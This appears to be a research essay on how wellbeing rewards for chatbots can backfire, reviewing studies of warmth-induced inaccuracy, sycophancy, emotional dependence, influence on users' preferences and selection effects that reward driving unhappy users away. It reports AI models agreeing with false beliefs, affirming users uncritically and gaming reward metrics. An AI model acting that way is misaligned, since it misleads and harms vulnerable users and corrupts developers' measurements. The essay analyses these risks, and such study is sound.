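In one illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model answers that the Earth isn't flat, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees with the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. To check whether extra training alone was the cause, they also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

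The experiment used imitation rather than a reward, so it shows what can happen once a model becomes warmer, whatever the cause. It also tested factual questions, which people may not often combine with personal confessions. But the warm models were least reliable with sad people, the people a wellbeing reward is supposed to help.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations and added a version that kept the original, neutral answers. Training on the neutral version did about as much damage or more. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They conclude that the main problem is training on conversations unlike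 the tests.

The two teams' controls seem to contradict each other, possibly because the neutral version used ChatGPT's old answers unchanged, whereas in the earlier study GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold answers. The old answers may be worse training examples.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that resembled the tests. Training on warm answers from this set left most abilities nearly unchanged, which supports their case, but the honesty results fit it less well. When every training answer was warm, honesty fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The test measured whether a model contradicts under pressure what it otherwise states to be true. All three models did better when the training answers were warm only for emotional questions and direct, firm or professional elsewhere. The test has only 125 questions, so the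 smaller drops could be partly chance, but the pattern suggests that making every answer warm itself reduces honesty.

Their last experiment comes closest to training on a wellbeing reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same starting model as in *RLVER*, with a language model's empathy ratings as the main reward. A smaller part of the reward was for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but they didn't check facts against a reference answer.

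| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of counselling replies (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 87% | 87% |

GPT-4o rated the counselling replies as better after training, but the model got worse at facts and honesty. The drop in honesty was about eight questions in a single training run on a small model, so the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. Its direction agrees with what Ibrahim and colleagues found.

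In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, but the other four showed no such pattern. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth also makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found similar refusal rates in warm and original models. Cheung and Yang's remedy is to train on conversations where the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calms things down.

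A model can probably be both warm and accurate if its training data include warm replies that disagree with people. A wellbeing reward alone would favour such replies only if users sounded better after being corrected, and many don't, at least not in the same conversation.

### Whether performed care still comforts people

It may not matter that a chatbot's care is a performance, as long as people feel better. A nurse who tells every patient they are doing really well can still calm a frightened one. Human therapists have stock phrases too, and presumably keep using them because they help.

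People do find AI replies caring. Zhang and Ive cite research in which GPT-4's replies showed nearly 45% more empathy than those of human peers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues in which third-party evaluators rated AI as more compassionate than human experts. Those evaluators weren't the people who needed help, so their ratings are weak evidence that the replies would comfort someone who did. Zhang and Ive also cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that patients prefer human responses.

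Wording alone can account for some of this. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of replies that were similar in length and content but differed in how empathetically GPT-4o had phrased them. People disagreed about how empathetic any given reply was, but they generally rated the more empathetic version higher. The empathetic phrasing may help someone who is lonely, but a scorer whose empathy ratings match people's will reward it even when the content is no better.

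When someone's grandmother has just died, a kind reply may be all a chatbot can usefully offer, and a higher wellbeing score could be accurate. Comfort helps much less when someone miserable asks whether they can stop taking their antidepressants tonight. They need the right answer, and a warm tone might make them more likely to trust a wrong one.

The phrases may also lose their effect with repetition. Someone who has read "that sounds really hard" every night for two months probably gets less from it than they did at first, but a reward model that scores each conversation separately will score it as highly as it did on the first night.

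## Feeling better now and doing worse later

A user can feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still end up worse off than if they had never had those conversations. This can happen even if the classifier makes no mistakes and the user hides nothing.

Suppose a woman has been seeing a man for two months. He takes days to answer her messages and never makes plans, and every Sunday evening she asks a chatbot whether he is losing interest. The chatbot could say that he is probably busy and seemed happy the last time they met. She would feel better, but by the next Sunday she would be worried again. Or it could say that what she describes isn't a good sign and that she could ask him. Suppose she does, and he says he doesn't want anything serious. She is miserable for two weeks and then gets over it.

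The table gives invented wellbeing scores for the start and end of each conversation, all of them accurate.

| Sunday | Comforting replies | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.4 → 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.4 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Total gain | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The comforting chatbot receives ten times as much reward because it relieves the same worry every week, and a worry that is gone can't be relieved again. If the reward were the score at the end of each conversation instead of the gain, the totals would be much closer, at 7.0 and 6.7, and the honest reply would have the higher total by the fourteenth week. But this helps only if she still uses the chatbot by then and training attributes her score to something it wrote three months earlier.

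Comfort is often the right answer. The man may really be busy, and some worries pass without a confrontation. The example assumes that comfort delays an honest look at the situation. There is now some experimental evidence on whether chatbots affect people this way.

### Being told you did nothing wrong

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed what they had done, and the others talked to one that didn't.

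People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right". They were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where online commenters had said they were in the wrong, then read a single reply. Affirming replies again made people surer of themselves (by 62% and 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 28% and 21%). The comparison replies agreed with the commenters, so their criticism may explain some of the difference. Warm and machine-like replies did not differ significantly in their effects, which suggests that making a chatbot less friendly wouldn't fix the problem.

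One possible reason is that affirming replies leave out the other person in the conflict. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

These experiments measured what people intended to do right after one exchange. Cheng's larger worry, as she told Stanford University (2026), is that people will lose the skill of handling uncomfortable situations, because AI makes it easy to avoid friction that can be good for a relationship. A study would have to follow people for longer than one conversation to test this.

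In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that argued back, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

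After each conversation, people in the sycophantic group felt better and more understood than people in the neutral group, and they were more inclined to act on the advice. A wellbeing classifier would have scored the sycophantic chatbot higher, and that score would have accurately reflected how people felt. But over the three weeks, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real social life, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, even though it spent just as much time with other people.

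Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a comparison effect. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. In a check with another 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more, so the researchers found no sign that the chatbot had turned users against their friends by taking the users' side.

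The drop in satisfaction is small, and it wasn't one of the trial's four main outcomes. Only one of those four changed. People in the sycophantic group came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They did not differ significantly from the neutral group in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility, or in how they rated themselves against the average person. Their general mood didn't differ significantly either, so a developer who followed up with a mood questionnaire would also have missed the harm.

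A shorter experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to the woman with the Sunday question. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough, and they expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand would take more effort. Someone who feels this way has less reason to call a friend who would be more candid with her than the chatbot.

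### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A chatbot can also make people feel better by behaving like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this behavior in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal.

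They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 percentage points |
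| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A reward based on users' mood at the end of each conversation would, on average, have favoured the relationship-seeking versions. But after a month of these small gains in mood, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing showed no benefit.

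Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes but no longer enjoy them. In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing to people over time, but people's sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. On its own, this pattern could be harmless, because excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people in healthy relationships also come to feel better understood, and in this trial that feeling declined.

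Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional topics. These trends in survey answers over a few weeks fall far short of a diagnosis of addiction, but one extra person in 11 would be a lot of people for a popular companion app.

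The warmest version put people off. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, about halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version. This is a problem for a wellbeing reward, because training toward the style people enjoy most would probably also produce the style they get most attached to. On the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified model to the peak.

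The trial also gives some reason for optimism. People came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more over the month and found them just as helpful. A developer who judged the versions by the first conversation alone would have overestimated how much people would later prefer the friendly ones.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group may have missed out on a benefit rather than gotten worse. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the politics group did better and the emotional group did about the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

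### The OpenAI–MIT trial

In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a professional voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three daily tasks. The tasks were a personal prompt such as reflecting on a treasured memory, a practical prompt such as learning to budget, or a conversation with no set topic.

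The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. A wellbeing classifier that accurately detected loneliness would have recorded an improvement, but it would have been unlikely to detect the drop in socialising.

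Neither average change shows the effect of using ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Something else, such as the season, may have made participants less lonely, and people who join a study at a bad time tend to feel better a month later anyway.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial with the start | No | Less loneliness, less socialising |
| Voice with text | Yes | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
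| Personal prompts with no set topic | Yes | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for time spent |
| Heavier with lighter use | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less socialising |

The last row gets the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, dependence and problematic use rose during the trial, but a bad month could have caused both the rise and the heavy use. The researchers first measured these two outcomes at the end of week one, so they couldn't detect changes in the first few days.

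Even the randomised comparisons have a weakness. They adjust for how long people talked to ChatGPT, which can itself depend on the version they were given. Among the heaviest-using tenth of participants, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, comparing people who talked for equally long removes that harm from the result.

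People who scored high on dependence and problematic use early on improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This comparison was also between randomly assigned versions, and it suggests that a warmer chatbot is not necessarily worse for the people most attached to it.

### Advice, and who benefits from it

The woman in the example might do well if the chatbot gave her good advice and she took it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

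Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% said they had done so even when the stakes were high. Yet their wellbeing was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. According to Luettgau and colleagues, both groups felt better after the conversations, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up.

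Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had gained slightly less than the hobby group. A reward based on how people feel at the end would therefore encourage the chatbot to steer them from their problems to their hobbies. By this trial's wellbeing measures, that would not have left them worse off in the long run, but a single conversation is a poor test of what happens when someone avoids a problem for a year.

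People who followed the advice did improve more than those who didn't. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it is more likely that people who are ready to make a change both take advice and feel better. Averages can hide harm to some people, so the trial also measured how many moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. Around 6 to 8% did, and the share was much the same whatever they had talked about.

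The clearest lasting benefit came from personalisation. People followed GPT-4o's advice slightly more often when it had background information about them (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their wellbeing at the follow-up was better than with impersonal advice. The gain was small, at 0.05 on a combined wellbeing scale, and only raised their wellbeing to the level of the hobby group's. The researchers think personalisation offset the harm of dwelling on a problem.

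Other studies they cite found that talking to a chatbot often improves wellbeing for a while. Many studies also examine chatbots designed to treat depression and anxiety, but researchers haven't agreed on how well these work in the long term. Most of the trials here tested general-purpose models in people who weren't seeking treatment, so they can't rule out lasting benefits from a product designed for people who need help.

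In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. Repeated use affected how close they felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than personalisation did. In the pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions to stop this. A company that rewarded emotional relief might not notice such escalation, because if the chatbot first makes a worry worse, there is more distress for it to relieve.

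### What users approve of

These trials used assigned topics and paid participants. For evidence from ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

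A language model classified only about 1 in 1,300 of the conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these.

Some of these are very similar to the Sunday conversations. Users asked whether a partner loved them or was manipulating them, and Claude confidently judged the partner after hearing only the user's side. In other conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and its advice included waiting three or four hours before sending the next one. Users sent the messages and came back for further instructions.

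In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Users' ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't true to their values. Some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. But users who had come to hold false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

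This reversal is only weakly reassuring, because the researchers could detect regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it, and people who come back to complain are likely to give a thumbs-down. If someone sends a breakup message written by a chatbot, regrets it and never mentions it again, their good rating stands. Users who don't realise they have come to believe something false have no reason to complain. A wellbeing classifier would miss both kinds of harm too.

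Other parts of the reward may not prevent this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for the reward model in RLHF) that favoured helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering.

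So this preference model was close to neutral. It would not itself have made Claude much more disempowering, but it would have done little to counteract an added wellbeing reward that favoured reassurance. The researchers deliberately chose difficult conversations and only picked from 32 replies, so the result may not hold for typical conversations or for stronger optimisation such as full training.

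### Whose standards to score by

The example so far assumes that the woman's standards stay the same, so better measurements later could show that comfort served her badly. But a year of comforting replies might change what she wants from a conversation. The trials found modest signs of such changes, including a greater wish for AI companionship and lower satisfaction with friends. If her standards change, a developer has to decide whether to use the old ones or the new ones.

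Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows from each choice. They describe a person at time t by a state θₜ, which covers everything that affects how the person judges things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let R(x; θ) be the value of an event x to someone in state θ. Over T weeks, with events x₀ to x at week T − 1, a developer could add up:

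- R(xₜ; θₜ), which scores each week by the person's standards at the time,
- R(xₜ; θ_T), which scores every week by their standards at the end, or
- R(xₜ; θ₀), which scores every week by their original standards.

Here is a small invented example. At first the woman mostly wants to know where she stands, so an honest week is worth 2 to her and a comforting week 1. After a comforting week she mostly wants reassurance, and then a comforting week is worth 3 and an honest one 0. An honest week returns her to her original standards. Over four weeks, the totals are:

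| Scored by her standards | Honest every week | Comforting every week |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 8 | 10 |
| At the end | 8 | 12 |
| At the start | 8 | 4 |

Scoring each week by her standards at the time rewards the chatbot for changing her. The chatbot earns one point less in the first comforting week, because she would have preferred honesty, but it earns 3 instead of 2 in each later week. Its total is higher from the third week on, so a chatbot trained on shorter periods would stay honest in this example. In other cases a short period makes things worse, because it ends before the harm appears. A wellbeing score for each conversation is closest to scoring by her standards at the time.

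Scoring by her later standards gives the chatbot even more reason to change her, because her original wishes no longer count. Comforting her scores higher even over a single week. Asking people after a year how satisfied they are has the same problem, even if they answer honestly. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this method too, since annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

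Her original standards favour honesty here only because she started out wanting it. If she had already wanted reassurance when the developer recorded her standards, comfort would score 12 and honesty 0. The chatbot would then have an incentive to keep her wanting reassurance, and even to persuade her to want it again if she began to want the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that served his original standards would encourage those patterns, though he might have come to question them without that encouragement.

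Judging a chatbot by the user's original standards can also lead it to change someone into a person who hates the result. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike being a poet. If his original ambition is the standard, the assistant should keep him working as a poet forever.

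The woman's later standards aren't necessarily wrong just because the chatbot produced them. If a coach persuades someone who dislikes running to try it, and after a week they love it, most people would say that the coach did them a favour and that their later standards are the better ones. Data about how satisfied people are can't distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same in both, so a developer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

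Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, including several designed to prevent unwanted influence, and found problems with all of them. The most cautious rule allows a chatbot to influence someone only if the outcome is at least as good as leaving them alone by every set of standards the person could come to hold. This would rule out manipulation that some version of the person would object to, but it would also rule out the running coach if the person who dislikes running would rather be left alone. In some of the paper's examples, the rule prevents the AI from acting at all.

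## Who stays and who is counted

A wellbeing score averaged over active users can also rise because unhappy people leave. This is a selection effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, and wellbeing runs from 0 to 10. Eighty users are at 7 and twenty are at 3. Ten of the unhappy users leave, and their wellbeing stays at 3. Everyone who still uses the chatbot then loses 0.2 points. The classifier is right about everyone it scores.

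| | Active users | Average of active users | Average of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| Half of the unhappy users leave | 90 | 6.56 | 6.20 |
| Everyone who remains loses 0.2 | 90 | 6.36 | 6.02 |

By the end, ninety people are worse off than at the start and nobody is better off, but the score has gone up by 0.16.

The departures raise the average by the share of users who leave times the gap between the average scores of those who stay and those who leave. Here that is 0.1 × (6.56 − 3), or 0.36 points, which is about 0.22 standard deviations. That is several times the effects on emotional and social health that Kirk and colleagues measured after a month of daily conversations. A developer looking for effects that small could easily mistake departures for an improvement.

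### Losing credit for recoveries

The ten people could also have left because they felt better and no longer needed the chatbot. The average for active users would still be 6.56. The chatbot therefore gets the same score whether ten people leave because it helped them recover or because it annoyed them.

Over a longer period, the more helpful chatbot can even score lower. For example, two chatbots for people going through a breakup might get the same number of newcomers every week, all starting at 3. With the first, people spend a week each at 3, 4, 5 and 6, then reach 7 and leave. With the second, people reach 5 in the third week, get stuck there and keep chatting for a year.

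| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of use | 4 | 52 |
| Wellbeing on leaving | 7 | 5 |
| Average of active users | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Weekly scores added up, per user | 18 | 257 |

The first chatbot's active users are always people who have just had a breakup, which lowers its average score. If the reward is the sum of the weekly scores, the second chatbot gets 14 times as much reward as the first.

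Tying the reward to retention has the same problem, and Meta chose heart reactions partly because they predicted retention. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives an example of a reward that adds up how many people from each demographic group are still taking part. This makes sense for something like speech recognition, where people who leave have probably had bad results, but less sense for emotional support, since a good therapist expects most clients to stop coming.

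### Four filters

Four factors determine whose wellbeing ends up in the average: who joins, who leaves, who provides enough information to score, and how often each person is counted.

Lonely people may be more likely to start using an AI companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

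A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a link can be. Suppose 60 of 200 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones use an AI companion but only a quarter of the others do. Then 30 of the 65 users (46%) are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, even though the companion hasn't affected anyone. If the companion then helps six of the lonely users stop being lonely, it will still look harmful, because 37% of its users will be lonely.

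The same filter affects a company's score over time. If an advertising campaign brings in thousands of students during exams, the average will probably fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

The people who stay aren't always the happier ones, either. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and followed up with 439 about a year later, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used them intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and those who kept up intensive use tended to have slightly lower wellbeing. If that pattern is general, average wellbeing among a companion app's active users would look too low. But the study can't show that the use lowered anyone's wellbeing, because people who feel worse may be more likely to keep chatting.

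Surveys also miss some users more than others. In the Character.AI study, people with higher wellbeing and heavier users were both less likely to answer the second survey. The biggest obstacle was that about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI chat assistants, 81.4% of the people who finished were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. Finishers were also a little more satisfied with ChatGPT (3.83 compared with 3.50). This difference wasn't statistically significant, but only 20 of those who gave up had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

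A classifier can infer wellbeing from conversations without questionnaires, but it still needs enough text. The students in *The Language of Well-Being* talked more when they were happy. If users also type more when they are happy, a rule that skips very short conversations would leave people out on their worst days.

An average wellbeing score can depend as much on how often each person is counted as on whether they are counted. Suppose 90 people with a wellbeing score of 7 chat once a week, and 10 people with a score of 4 chat 20 times a week. The average over people is 6.7, but the average over conversations is 4.9 because the ten heavy users account for 200 of the 290 conversations. If those ten halve their use but feel no different, the average over conversations rises to 5.4. It rises by the same amount if the 90 happier people chat twice as often, so a chatbot could raise its score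 by getting happier people to talk more.

A reward for each conversation would also make training depend mostly on those ten people. One argument for this is that they spend the most time with the chatbot and may have the most to gain or lose. But a developer who hasn't thought about it may believe the chatbot is learning from users in general.

### When training causes the selection

In most of these examples, selection only misleads the people who read the score. They might launch the wrong version or take credit for an improvement that didn't happen. The chatbot hasn't learned to drive anyone away, though it could under some kinds of training.

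Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, explain when a system has an incentive to change its audience. Their main example is a news recommender that predicts what people will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away exists whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. The paper calls this incentive hidden if training never lets the system benefit from its effect on the later audience.

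Training a chatbot on old conversations hides it, because no user is there to leave. For the chatbot to learn to drive unhappy users away, three conditions would have to hold:

- Its replies affect who comes back.
- The reward includes scores from after people have had a chance to leave.
- People who leave count as missing instead of as badly off.

A developer would meet all three by training on months of contact with the same users and rewarding the average score of those still active.

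If the developer adds up users' scores instead of averaging them, the total in the example with 100 users falls from 620 to 590 when the ten unhappy people leave. The chatbot therefore gets more reward by keeping them, even if they would be better off without it. But if the developer subtracts 5 from every score, so that low wellbeing counts as negative, the total rises from 120 to 140 when they leave. Subtracting a constant makes no difference when training only ranks replies, but it can determine whether keeping an unhappy user raises the reward once the chatbot can influence how many people it talks to.

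The incentive can also come from outside the chatbot's own training. In a test by Krueger and colleagues, a simple agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but one point less in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, and under ordinary training it nearly always defected, as intended.

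The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With a large population, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. Agents that had cooperated earlier tended to do better when the procedure compared them, so it copied them. One simple algorithm also learned to cooperate in three of five runs without population-based training, so a short-sighted reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

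A company could do something similar by accident. Suppose it tests two versions of its chatbot for a month, each on 100 users like those in the first example. Version A helps nobody, and half of its 20 unhappy users leave. Version B raises all 20 of its unhappy users from 3 to 4.5, and everyone stays. The average over active users is 6.56 for A and 6.50 for B, so the company keeps A and builds on it. If it repeats this every month, it gradually selects chatbots that unhappy people don't want to use, even if the reward used to train each version only scores single replies.

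The evidence that this could affect an audience comes from a simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news service in which recommendations changed both readers' interests and how likely each type of reader was to return. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their audience also changed faster. A single type of reader typically dominated the audience after a few hundred steps. Because the researchers had built this drift into the simulation, the result shows that the training method can speed up such a change, but not how fast real audiences change. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that more capable systems are better at exploiting the incentive.

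Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefited from the changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Groups that fade from the data

Unhappy users can also lose influence over training even if nothing rewards the chatbot for driving them away. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that developers retrain on data from current users. If a system makes more mistakes for one group, more of that group leave. Developers then train the next version on less data from that group, and it serves them even worse.

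In their model, the number of users from a group in the next round is

λ′ = λν + b,

where λ is the current number, ν is the share who stay and b is the number of newcomers. If ν doesn't change, the group settles at b/(1 − ν). Suppose 1,000 cheerful people and 1,000 grieving people start using a chatbot every month, and 95% of the cheerful ones stay from one month to the next but only 80% of the grieving ones do. The numbers settle at 20,000 and 5,000. Grieving people are half of those who join but only a fifth of the users the next version learns from.

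A model can lose almost all of one group's users even if it starts out serving two equal-sized groups about equally well. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with a simple classifier. By chance, it was slightly less accurate for one group, so slightly more of that group left, and the next version fitted the other group a little better. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the group that had been leaving faster. This classifier could only draw one straight line, so improving it for one group made it worse for the other. A large chat model can respond differently to cheerful and grieving people, so it would probably be less likely to lose one group almost entirely.

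Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They trained next-word suggestion systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers used a system to retype ten tweets in one of these dialects, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. The test is only moderately realistic, because nobody actually left and the workers were copying a dialect they might not speak themselves.

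One remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst and ignores those it already handles well. It doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the median satisfaction of people with African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for the other group were only slightly worse.

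This could help a chatbot learn from unhappy users while they still use it. But as Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge, the method can treat bad data as if it came from a badly served minority. A wellbeing classifier would produce plenty of bad data, such as the 490 false alarms in the earlier crisis classifier example. The method also can't give extra weight to people who no longer appear in the data.

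*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that decisions that look fair at each step can still shrink a group's share of users over time if they equalise something other than what drives people away. For example, a company could give older and younger users the same average wellbeing score and still lose the older ones because they worry about privacy.

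Other researchers have built departures into models of recommender systems. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, point out that in the standard model a recommender's choices affect its reward but not how long a user stays. In their model, dissatisfied users may leave for good. The recommender has to infer each user's type from their responses, and a poor guess can drive the user away before the recommender learns more. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gave simulated users a satisfaction level that rose when they clicked on a recommendation and fell when they didn't. When the recommendations were random, users began to leave after about 30 recommendations, and all 1,000 users had left by about 80.

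In these models, simulated users leave only because the system has served them badly, never because their problem is over. That is reasonable for news or films, but a developer who used such a model for a wellbeing reward would train the chatbot as if every user who recovered and left had been served badly.

### Following everyone

The standard fix is to measure everyone in the experiment, including those who left, and compare them by the version they were originally given. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. In the comparison of versions A and B, the company would find that the ten people who left A were still at 3. The averages would then be 6.20 for A and 6.50 for B, correctly ranking B higher.

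People who have left write nothing for a classifier to score, so the company has to ask them how they are. A score based on conversations could miss benefits of giving up AI, such as those reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

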